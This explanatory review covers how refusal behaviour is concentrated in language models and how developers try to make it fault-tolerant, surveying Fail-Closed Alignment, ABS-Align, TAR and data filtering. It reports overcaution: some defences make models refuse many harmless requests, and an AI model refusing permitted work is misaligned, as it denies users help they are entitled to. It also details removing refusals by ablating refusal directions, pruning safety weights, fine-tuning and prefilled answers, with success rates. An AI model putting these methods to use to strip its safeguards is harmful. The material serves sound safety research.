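Super weights help create massive activations, which are internal values thousands of times larger than usual. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that one or two early blocks produce these values, mostly at the first token of the text. Residual connections carry them through the middle of the network, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that massive activations appear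 abruptly in one layer.

In between, normalization shrinks everything else at that position to almost nothing, so the later layers receive nearly the same list of numbers regardless of the text. Many attention heads attend to this constant by default when there is nothing useful to look up. These heads may overlap in function, but they all rely on this constant, so losing it is a common-cause failure. The need to cancel the huge values may also help explain why removing the last layers does so much damage.

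Super weights matter only partly because of the massive activation they create. Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama-7B and then restored the activation. Average accuracy recovered to about 50%, below the original 70%.

Models can predict well without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained models with seven billion weights from scratch. The standard design had a largest internal value of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. Adding an extra normalization step after each block cut the largest value to 520 and slightly improved perplexity to 9.8. Another variant had a largest value of 92 and a perplexity of 10.0. Training without weight decay raised the largest value to 12,275. They did not test whether the models with smaller values were harder to break.

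### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models divide each layer's ordinary neurons into groups called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few experts for each token. One might expect this design to have fewer weak points, since most experts are idle at any moment. But Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found a few experts in each model that produce its massive activations. Removing them did far more harm than removing random experts:

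| Model | Critical experts removed | Average score before | After | After removing random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

The averages for DeepSeek-R1 come from harder tests of mathematics, science and programming, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The same experts were critical on different kinds of text, both before and after the developers trained the models to follow instructions.

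*Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), a company blog post, describes a small search for single critical weights, or super weights, in four mixture-of-experts models. Only Qwen3 stopped writing coherent text when Wesel zeroed the candidate weights, and its candidates were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had found. Wesel suggests that the other models' training spreads work more evenly among experts, but did not test this, and the search may have missed weights elsewhere. A model without a super weight can still have a critical expert or group of neurons.

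The searches for critical weights, neurons and experts all used models with downloadable weights. Outsiders can't run such searches on the strongest commercial models, because those models' weights are private.

### Designed and learned redundancy compared

Designers of fault-tolerant circuits decide which faults to tolerate, then add the parts needed to correct them. With ordinary training, researchers discover afterward which faults a model happens to tolerate.

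| | Designed redundancy | Redundancy from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent copies | Several copies of each part, which the proof assumes fail independently | Parts with overlapping functions, many of which rely on the same few values |
| Voting step | Majority gates or medians outvote wrong values | Usually none, and residual connections add wrong values to correct ones |
| Repeated restoration | A restoring stage follows each computing step | Self-repair is partial and varies from token to token |
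| Known fault model | The designer chooses it before building | None, though researchers test particular faults later |
| Known margin | A proof gives a failure rate or a number of faults | Tests estimate it for one model and one set of tasks |

The lack of a vote matters more than these experiments suggest, because nearly all of them test only crash faults, in which a component is removed or set to zero. A component that sends a huge wrong value can distort a sum far more.

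### Why good average behavior is not a guarantee

The average damage from random faults can be tiny even if the worst case is total collapse. Llama-7B has about seven billion weights, one of which is a super weight. If 7,000 random weights are lost, the chance that the super weight is among them is about one in a million. Losing it raises perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211, which is an increase in loss of about 5.4, so it adds only 0.0000054 to the average increase. No practical number of random tests would reveal the super weight. But in a million running copies, each with its own 7,000 random faults, about one would lose it.

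Perplexity, an average over text, can understate damage too. Removing the ten critical experts from DeepSeek-R1 raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 3.3 to only 5.2, a smaller rise than removing some layers causes, but its score on a mathematics competition fell from 79% to zero.

Once engineers know about a super weight, they can protect it with little overhead, for example by storing three copies and taking a vote. Proving that no other weak point remains is much harder. For example, the four critical neurons in the Llama models looked harmless when tested alone, in pairs and in threes.

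### Training with faults

Developers can instead expose a model to faults during training. McCourt and colleagues simulated chip errors, and their results suggest that gradient descent can learn efficient protection when the loss includes the faults. But they measured only how well the model predicted on average under the random errors used in training.

It is less clear how much dropout helps a language model. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They did not train a matching model with dropout, so their results don't show how much dropout adds.

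Dropout should help most against the loss of very small groups of neurons. If it removes each neuron with probability 0.1, independently for every token, any particular group of three disappears together about once in 1,000 tokens. If the model failed each time, its loss would rise, so training would push it to rely less on that group. But a particular group of twenty disappears together about once in 10²⁰ tokens. A training run of 15 trillion tokens would almost certainly never include that case, but an attacker could create it by disabling those twenty neurons.

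## How concentrated safety behavior is inside language models

Losing a few critical neurons can make a language model output gibberish, but losing only its refusals is more dangerous. Experiments on models with downloadable weights show that deliberate changes can remove refusals while leaving most other abilities intact, so refusals are less protected against targeted removal than general ability is. The experiments don't show that random faults would destroy refusals first.

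Researchers measure how concentrated safety behavior is by removing a set of components and recording how the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the model answers) and the score on ordinary tasks change. If the attack success rate rises sharply and the task score barely falls, the removed components matter mainly for safety. If both change sharply, the model may be too damaged to refuse. The comparison also needs a control, such as removing the same number of random components from the same layers.

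### Weights that matter mainly for safety

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights that contribute to refusals but contribute little to ordinary answers. They tested Llama-2-chat models with 7 and 13 billion weights. In the smaller model, removing less than 3% of the weights raised attack success on 100 harmful prompts from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. They found the same pattern when they divided each weight matrix into simple components called ranks. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, about 2.5%, disabled most refusals.

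Refusals depend on more than the 3%, which is only the part that can be removed without much damage to the model's other abilities. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusals, whether or not ordinary answers also needed them, accuracy fell to about 35%. A model can't decline a request for help with fraud without first processing what the request is about, so refusals depend heavily on general ability.

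By contrast, removing 10% of the weights at random pushed accuracy below 50% and also noticeably weakened safety. Because the two scores use different scales, the test doesn't establish whether refusals or general ability is more robust to random faults.

Protecting the safety-specific weights would not be enough to preserve refusals. Wei and colleagues froze 67% of the weights, starting with the most safety-relevant, and trained the rest on 100 ordinary examples. Attacks still succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 94% when no weights were frozen. The researchers suggest that training can create new ways around the original safety mechanism.

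### Neurons, attention heads and experts

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) took versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B without safety training and replaced the outputs of selected neurons with those from a safety-trained version. Replacing the outputs of 20,000 neurons, between 2.9 and 5.7% of the total, recovered over 90% of the trained version's safety score. Replacing the outputs of the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect.

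The 20,000 neurons are therefore enough to carry the effect of safety training, but they may not be necessary, because Chen and colleagues did not test whether the trained model still refuses without them. Many of the same neurons also matter for helpfulness, which requires different activity from them. By comparison, losing 3 to 45 critical neurons can ruin a model's general ability. So safety is not obviously concentrated in fewer neurons than general ability is, though the comparison is imperfect because one experiment restored a behavior and the other destroyed one.

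Studies disagree on whether safety behavior is concentrated in a few attention heads. According to *SafeSeek* (2026), Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that safety often depends on a small subset of heads, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reached the same conclusion. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) locates the most influential refusal heads in the lower layers. But *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found no such small group in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights or a Phi-3 model with 14 billion.

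In mixture-of-experts models, a few experts or routers can be essential for refusals, according to several 2025 and 2026 papers that *SafeStart* (2026) summarizes. Operators sometimes compress these models or run fewer experts per token to save time, and either change can weaken refusals even without an attacker. Storing weights at lower precision, by contrast, hardly affects the safety of most models.

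### From one refusal direction to several

At each token, a model might hold a list of 4,096 numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern across that list, and a single number measures how strongly the pattern is present. Ablating the direction subtracts the pattern from the list, so that this measure becomes zero, and changes nothing else in the list.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single refusal direction largely controls whether a model refuses. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights, removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, repeated the removal on four models with 200 harmful prompts, and attack success rose sharply in all four.

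A single direction can involve thousands of neurons. If it is spread evenly over 4,096 of them, setting 41 to zero at random removes only about 1% of it. Random crashes would then barely weaken the direction, but someone able to change many weights could erase it. The experiments also remove the direction throughout the network at once, so a backup in a later layer that used the same direction would disappear too. This makes the test more like a common-cause failure than the loss of one part.

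Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that more than one direction controls refusal. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of these directions with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions with no negative weights. Many of the 256 directions they sampled from each cone controlled refusals, though the weakest samples worked less well as the cones gained dimensions.

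The basic directions are at right angles, so removing one from a list of numbers leaves the others in that list unchanged. But later layers compute new numbers from the altered list, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction could weaken a perpendicular one in those layers. They therefore searched for directions that do not affect each other in this way, and found several whose removal disabled refusals significantly more often than removing a random direction did. In Gemma-2-2B, removing more of them together had a larger effect, but it took four to exceed the effect of removing the original single direction.

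*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, including refusals of prompts that were harmful, too vague to answer, or asked for something the model cannot do. Each kind had its own direction, yet adding any of the 11 had almost the same effect. In Gemma, which refused half of a test set of 200 prompts chosen to give that balance, it raised refusals to at least 92% on both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal, for example from a moral objection to a statement that the model has no body. Adding random combinations of internal features had much weaker effects.

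In Gemma, removing a direction based on one kind of refusal undid at most 14% of refusals in a mixed set of harmful prompts, whereas removing a direction based on all 11 kinds undid 81%. Removing the combined direction undid 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals have a common core and many specialized features that affect their style.

### Several causes without a spare

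Several features can each cause refusal without being backups for one another, because they may be successive steps in one process. For example, one feature might detect harm, a second might turn that into a decision to refuse, and a third might produce the words of the refusal. Activating any of them may then cause a refusal, but removing any one of them prevents it.

Three tests help to distinguish the possibilities. Researchers can remove one feature, remove several together, or add one alone to a harmless request. For two features, the expected results are:

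| Arrangement | Remove one | Remove both | Add one alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, where one feature activates the next | Refusal fails | Refusal fails | Causes refusal |
| Spares, where either is enough | Refusal survives | Refusal fails | Causes refusal |
| Sum, where only both together reach the threshold | Refusal fails | Refusal fails | Causes refusal if strong enough |
| By-products, which accompany refusal without causing it | Refusal survives | Refusal survives | No effect |

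Adding a feature cannot by itself show whether the model has a spare for it, because researchers choose how much to add. Suppose two features each contribute 3 and the model refuses when the total reaches 5. Adding 5 units of either feature causes refusal, but removing either one leaves 3, so the model no longer refuses. If the threshold were 3, either feature would be enough, and each would be a spare for the other. Redundancy therefore depends on whether the remaining total still reaches the threshold after a loss, as well as on the number of features.

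Ordinary models mostly fail the single-removal test, since removing one direction is enough to disable refusals. Coalson and Hong therefore argue that any redundancy among refusal features is not functional. They also tested two specially trained variants of Llama-3-8B, each of which had several directions that caused refusals when added. Removing ten directions together raised attack success to 97% in one variant but only 1% in the other.

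There is direct evidence that models refuse harmful requests through a chain of steps, first recognizing the harm and then refusing. *Minionese* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Manipulated prompts can suppress the refusal while the model's activations still mark the request as harmful. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates alone cannot show whether recognition or a later step failed. Developers need to know which one failed because fixing recognition requires more or better safety data, whereas fixing a later step requires repairing the connection between recognition and refusal.

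Some features act as spares that can preserve many refusals, though far from all, when other features are removed. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) studied internal features of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 861 harmful prompts. Some features that seemed essential to refusal were inactive in the intact model and switched on only after the removal of others, a form of self-repair. When the researchers removed both the active and the dormant features, Llama answered about 70% of the prompts harmfully, compared with 43% when they left the dormant ones in place. For Gemma, the figures were 33% and 12%.

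### Why one direction can matter so much

One explanation is that developers usually train models to refuse only after long pretraining on general text. By then the model already has features for harmful topics and for declining requests, and strengthening one connection between them may be enough to fit the training data. After that, a second connection would hardly lower the loss. Joad and colleagues support this explanation by citing a 2024 finding by Kissane and colleagues that models already refuse many requests before they are trained to follow instructions, and that refusal directions found after that training also work in the model from before it.

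*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether building safety into pretraining helps a model keep refusing harmful requests after an estimated refusal direction is removed. The study compared versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after the removal. The ordinary version lost many of its refusals. The version that lost the fewest was trained on filtered text, cautionary rewrites of unsafe text, labels marking harmful content and example refusals.

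But a version pretrained on only the filtered text and the rewrites also lost many refusals, so early training is not enough by itself. The variety of safety signals may matter more than their timing. Qwen3, another model in the comparison, lost no refusals. It may have spare refusal mechanisms, or the estimated direction may have missed the mechanism that matters.

A different explanation is that refusals depend on a shared decision near the start of the answer. Harmful requests cover many subjects, but refusals tend to begin with the same few words, and each word influences the next. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined 32,768 candidate features in a small model. Several made up the model's refusal direction, but only the one that writes the opening token of a refusal accounted for the direction's causal effect. Prakash and colleagues likewise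 relied on an earlier finding that the probability of starting with "I" closely tracks whether a model refuses.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models and found that they decide to refuse in different ways. Some commit early, while in others the decision stays reversible. Refusal depends specifically on harm in some models, but on broader moral content in one. Brief training and a shared refusal decision are compatible explanations, since the training could strengthen a decision that many kinds of refusal already share.

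### What the removal tests can miss

Other safety behaviors, such as not deceiving users and admitting when it doesn't know something, may be organized differently in a model than refusal is. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the same search found no single feature for confidently wrong answers. Joad and colleagues found that even some refusals survived when they removed the safety direction. In categories unrelated to safety, such as vague requests, 30 to 50% of refusals remained.

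Ablation can also create internal states that don't normally occur. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) warns that removing many attention heads may make text generation collapse, which makes refusals seem to depend on those heads more than they do. Self-repair can instead hide a head's importance. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) therefore replaced neuron outputs with average values instead of zeros in ten models that process images and text. It compared the effects with those of 300 control neurons and repeated the search to find backups.

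The choice of control can overturn a conclusion. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, adding a harm direction to Llama-3.1-8B at first appeared to reverse 23% of the model's judgments. Adding it reversed none in a stricter test that matched the size of the change to that of a random direction.

Finally, refusals are easy to misjudge. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer lacked typical refusal phrases, so gibberish could count as compliance. Their accuracy tests make it unlikely that the models broke down completely, but don't check each answer. Prakash and colleagues instead used a classifier for harmful content. Agnihotri and colleagues found that keyword scoring can also make the opposite error, counting an answer that opens with a standard disclaimer as a refusal even when it goes on to help.

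## Training safety behavior to survive lost or altered components

In many language models, removing one direction from the activations is enough to disable refusals. Developers can try to prevent this by damaging the model during training and rewarding it for refusing anyway. Gradient descent then favors backup mechanisms for refusal, because the loss is higher without them. But training can include only some kinds of damage, so developers need further tests to find out whether the protection extends to others.

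### Making refusal the default

Engineers classify devices by how they behave when a part fails. A firewall is fail-open if it lets all traffic through when its filter crashes, and fail-closed if it blocks all traffic.

Coalson and Hong argue that ordinary language models are fail-open, because a model whose refusal mechanism stops working answers the harmful request. They propose Fail-Closed Alignment, which trains a model to have several refusal mechanisms so that it still refuses when some of them fail. The method is slightly weaker than its name suggests, because the model still answers if all of them fail. A strictly fail-closed model would answer only after a working mechanism had approved the request.

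The training has ten rounds. In each round, Coalson and Hong search for a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing and whose addition makes it refuse harmless requests. They then remove this direction and all the earlier ones from the activations on harmful requests, at every layer and token, and train the model to refuse without them. If q₁ to q_k are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together cover all the directions found so far, the removal replaces the model's list of numbers h with

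h′ = h − Σ (q_i · h) q_i,

where q_i · h measures how strongly q_i is present. With 4,096 numbers per token, removing ten directions leaves 4,086 dimensions, which is plenty of room for another route to refusal.

The loss has two parts:

L = −Σ log p(y_t | directions removed) + λ Σ KL(p₀ ‖ p)

The first part covers harmful requests. The y_t are the tokens of a refusal, and the loss falls as the model makes them more likely despite the removal. The second part covers harmless requests, with nothing removed. KL(p₀ ‖ p) measures how far the model's next-token probabilities, p, have moved from those of the original model, p₀. Without this part, the model could reduce its loss by refusing everything. In a test on Gemma2-2B, setting λ to 0 left the model complying with only 41% of harmless requests. Setting it to 2 raised compliance to 94.5% but raised attack success from 0.1% to 1.8%. Coalson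 and Hong chose λ = 1.

The method requires little data or computation. It uses about 10,000 prompts per round, and each update takes about twice as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model).

### Resistance to prompts and to removal

Coalson and Hong compared their method with four others on five chat models with 2 to 14 billion weights, using harmful requests rewritten by six kinds of prompt attack. Some attacks search automatically for effective wording, and others use role play, persuasion or scrambled text. Of the four other methods, latent adversarial training adds worst-case disturbances to the model's internal values during training, and embedding adversarial training adds them to its numerical input. DeepRefusal removes one refusal direction at random layers and tokens. Recovery training uses examples in which an answer starts harmfully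 and then turns into a refusal.

| Defense | Average attack success | Compliance with harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 95.4% |
| Fail-Closed Alignment | 1.6% | 88.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 77.6% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 76.9% |
| Embedding adversarial training | 4.5% | 70.5% |
| Recovery training | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The two best defenses are trained spares and latent adversarial training, and the difference in how well they resist prompts is not statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.051). Models with trained spares have a larger advantage in helpfulness, although the training data included prompts from the same two collections as the harmless test prompts. Even so, Llama2-7B's compliance with harmless prompts that sound dangerous fell from 72% to 46%.

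The two methods differ much more when someone damages the model internally. Coalson and Hong computed new refusal directions for the trained models and removed them one at a time. Across four models, attack success averaged 2.5% for Fail-Closed Alignment and 22.4% for latent adversarial training. A model can therefore resist harmful prompts well and still depend heavily on one refusal direction.

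A difference in training also explains the earlier result for two variants of Llama3-8B. Removing all ten directions raised attack success from 0% to 1% in the variant trained with Fail-Closed Alignment, but to 97% in the variant trained with only the newest direction removed in each round. The second variant could keep using the earlier directions during training, so it never had to refuse without them. As with dropout, training protected against the combinations of losses it included.

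However, the model does not have ten working copies of its refusal mechanism. Directions six to ten are barely active on harmful prompts. When Coalson and Hong added the directions to harmless requests one at a time, only three of the ten reduced compliance to below 10%. They suggest that the model learned in the later rounds to refuse in nonlinear ways that no direction captures. If so, removing the ten directions leaves this nonlinear mechanism intact, so the test doesn't measure how easily it would fail.

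The training worked least well against attacks that write the beginning of the model's answer. These still succeeded against the trained Llama3-8B 83.5 to 87.5% of the time, depending on how much they wrote. Across all five models, the training reduced these attacks' average success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. Removing a newly computed direction from Llama3-8B also let 17% of harmful requests succeed. With Llama2-7B, the six prompt attacks succeeded 1% of the time on average, but 14% of requests succeeded when the attacker could try up to 7,200 random variations of each.

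### Training without the safety neurons

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) applies a similar idea to neurons. Its method, ABS-Align, first compares each neuron's activity on pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless. It marks the 1% of neurons with the largest differences as safety-critical, sets them to zero and repeats the search, for five rounds in total.

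Training starts with only the most important of these neurons set to zero. As the model learns from pairs of answers to prefer the safe one, ABS-Align gradually sets the rest of the marked neurons to zero, until the model has to refuse without any of them. ABS-Align then restores the neurons unchanged, so the finished model has both the old neurons and whatever it learned to use in their place.

To test the result, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko repeated the search for safety-critical neurons on the finished model and removed the ones they found. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much specific and convincing help it gave with a harmful request. For each request, they counted only the worst answer from all rounds of removal.

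| Model | Neurons removed, before ABS-Align | After ABS-Align | After, with three times as many rounds | Direction removed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

The training also protects against removing a refusal direction, although it never included this kind of removal. It protects less consistently against another method of finding safety neurons, which still reached 0.44 on Qwen3-4B, down from 0.89.

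In Gemma-2-2B, training lowered the score most, from 0.71 to 0.23, when the safety neurons were switched off gradually. The same training lowered it to 0.38 when all the safety neurons were switched off at once, to 0.50 when random neurons were switched off, and to 0.52 when none were. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko expected switching off all the safety neurons at once to work less well than doing so gradually, because the model then has to relearn refusal almost from scratch and also loses some general ability.

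ABS-Align needs only 2,000 training examples, but it must keep a second copy of the model in memory for comparison. Of 100 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, Gemma refused 4%, up from 2%, while the other three models refused the same share as before or less. DeepRefusal also protected Llama-3-8B well in these tests, but the model then refused 48% of the harmless prompts. In Coalson and Hong's tests on a different selection of such prompts, it refused 30%.

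No one has tested the old or the new neurons alone, so it is unclear whether either group could produce refusals without the other. The rest of the network changed while the old neurons were off, so they may no longer do their original job even with their original weights restored. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge that they did not directly measure how widely the model distributes its safety behavior. They also exclude further training from their fault model.

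### Further training as tampering

Anyone who has downloaded a model can fine-tune it on examples of harmful answers, which may change every weight slightly. If each of eight billion weights changes by 0.0001, the total change has a length of about 9, nearly 400 times the radius of 0.023 in the earlier smoothing certificate example.

Spare refusal mechanisms offer little obvious protection against training on harmful answers. Gradient descent adjusts whatever is currently producing refusals, and if a dormant spare takes over, the next steps can adjust that too. The attacker doesn't need to know how many spares exist or where they are. This training can therefore cause what fault-tolerance engineers call a common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes all the copies fail together.

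No safeguard in the weights can withstand unlimited retraining, because an attacker could replace all the weights with those of a harmful model of the same design. A guarantee therefore has to assume a limit on the attacker's data or computing power. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker uses far fewer resources than training a model from scratch would require.

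Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), was an early attempt to make a language model withstand hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as training to refuse. TAR then simulates attacks by fine-tuning temporary copies of the model on harmful data for 64 steps. It measures how unsafe each copy has become and changes the original weights so that the next attack will do less damage. The loss is

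L = λ₁ · average of L_safe(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_keep(θ),

where θ stands for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L_safe is high if the attacked copy is unsafe, and L_keep is high if the original model has lost useful abilities. To save computation, TAR calculates how the attacked copy's weights should change and applies that change directly to the original weights, without tracing its effect back through all 64 steps.

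The choice of L_safe mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's training loss high, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then quickly fell. For dangerous knowledge, they instead rewarded the attacked copy for spreading its predictions evenly over the possible tokens, which hindered the attacker throughout the simulated attack.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tests TAR, a method for training safeguards to survive fine-tuning. It measures knowledge related to biological weapons with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. The unprotected Llama-3-8B scored 70.5%. The protected model scored 28.1% before tampering and 35.2% on average after 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, whereas models with other defenses returned to between 61% and 66%. The protected model's score on unrelated questions was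 54.7%, down from 67.3% without TAR. TAR helped much less with refusals. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

### How the claims for TAR weakened

An average over attacks can be misleading because an attacker needs only one to succeed. If a single run of an attack succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of five runs succeeds 83% of the time. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, changing only the random order of the training data. The best run of each attack brought accuracy on the biological questions back above 60%, close to the unprotected model's. Small changes to the training settings made the attacks succeed more consistently.

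Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked partly by making the first steps of the attacker's training unstable, which would mean the model still had much of the knowledge. They also found that the protected model often wrote nonsense, even when answering harmless biology questions. Its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 74% to 5%, a loss the original evaluation had missed.

They recommend that developers specify exactly which kinds of tampering a safeguard can withstand, and compare this to the ratings of physical safes. One such rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer knows that it may not withstand other tools or a longer attack. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported that TAR's protection varied with the attacker's training method and settings.

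A model that resists retraining may still be vulnerable to simpler tampering. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and SEAM, a method that trains a model so that learning harmful answers damages its general ability, much as some tamper-resistant chips erase their memory when someone interferes with them. Both methods are designed to resist further training. Removing a refusal direction requires no training, so it need not trigger the damage, and Kuo and colleagues found that it could still disable many refusals in the protected models. Including this removal in the defensive training reduced the success of these simpler attacks by 10 to 20%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, also argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance.

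### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model has never learned something, an attacker cannot recover it by removing a safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore filtered the text before training. They took a list of keywords from documents about biology with dangerous uses. In the two-stage version, a small language model screens documents that contain at least two of these keywords to determine which to keep. More than 90% of documents skip this second step, so the filtering adds less than 1% to the training computation. A stricter version drops every document that the keyword list flags, about 8 to 9% of the total.

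"Deep Ignorance" compares models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on tasks unrelated to biological threats. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about such threats, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Those 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the original training text, so the result does not show that a larger effort would fail.

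Unlike redundancy, filtering does not require any component to survive, because the protection comes from missing information. But an attacker can supply that information. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge when it appeared in the prompt, for example from a web search. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material helped, but none of the defenses they tested withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists tamper-resistant protection against such attacks as an unsolved problem.

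Filtering training data also works only for some harms. A developer can try to leave out the specialized knowledge needed to make a pathogen more dangerous, but writing a threatening letter takes only ordinary language. The model will still be able to do harmful tasks like the letter, so it has to refuse them, and those refusals still have to survive tampering.

### Testing defenses with stronger attacks

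Results from different defenses are hard to compare because their developers chose different attacks. *TamperBench* tests all the defenses in the same way. For each model and type of tampering, it tries 40 settings and keeps the most harmful result that lowers the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, an attack might count as successful even if the model agreed to everything but could no longer give useful help.

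Each of the 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1, under at least one type of tampering. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B. One of these used ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse with a refusal direction removed, as DeepRefusal does. ReFAT gave no clear protection overall, so learning to refuse without one direction does not seem to prepare a model for retraining. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on the general test from about 45% to 18% before any tampering.

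Some defenses help against weak attacks. One attack was limited to 64 training steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data, and the defenses were tuned against it. A defense called Booster then lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and a version of TAR lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full-strength attack, scores stayed at 0.82 or above.

Such limited protection could still be useful against accidents. Many people fine-tune models for harmless purposes and unintentionally weaken the models' refusals. After harmless fine-tuning, the ordinary Llama-3-8B had an average harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.26 for a version whose training had pushed harmful and harmless representations apart. That version did no better than the ordinary one against deliberate tampering.

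### Trained spares and designed copies

Measured against the theory of reliable circuits, the four main methods compare as follows:

| Method | Independent copies | Voting step | Tests adapted to the defense | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-Closed Alignment | Partly shown | No | Yes, for prompts and new directions | No |
| ABS-Align | Not measured | No | Partly, with the same search and more rounds | No |
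| TAR | None intended | No | Yes, and outside researchers broke it | No |
| Data filtering | None intended | No | Yes, and combined attacks succeeded | No |

Coalson and Hong call refusal mechanisms independent if one still works after another is removed. The proofs for majority voting use a different definition, in which the failure of one copy does not make another more likely to fail. The prompt attacks in Coalson and Hong's tests weakened all five active directions at once, some by as little as 10% and others by up to 58%. Coalson and Hong emphasize that no attack fully suppressed them all, which explains why the model usually still refused. But the failures are clearly related, so one cannot simply multiply their probabilities.

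The lack of a vote also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. Suppose three independent mechanisms each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones. If any one of them can trigger a refusal, the model misses only 0.1% of harmful requests but refuses 5.9% of harmless ones. With a majority vote, it would miss 2.8% and wrongly refuse 0.1%. Real models add up many contributions instead of following either rule exactly, but the example shows why adding spare refusal mechanisms can make a model less helpful, while majority voting can reduce both kinds of error.

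No one has proved how much damage any of these trained models can withstand. A very narrow certificate would be feasible for Fail-Closed Alignment. Its ten directions have 1,024 possible combinations, so testing every combination on 200 prompts would take about 205,000 runs. Coalson and Hong tested only cumulative removals, from the first direction alone, to the first two, and so on up to all ten. If the model always picks the top-scoring token and a reliable grader judges the answers, a complete test would show whether removing any combination disables refusal on those prompts. It would not cover new prompts or the infinitely many other directions an attacker could choose.

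## Detecting corrupted weights and faulty arithmetic

An operator can also leave the network unchanged and check the computer that runs it. A model with the right weights and correct arithmetic refuses requests just as it did when its developers tested it. The operator therefore only needs to detect damage and doesn't need to know how it would affect refusals.

### Silent data corruption

Hardware sometimes produces a wrong result without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google and Meta reported in 2021 that this happened more often in their data centers than software engineers expected. Khosla (2026) recounts in *Calibrating the Checksum* that Google traced the corruption to manufacturing defects in processors.

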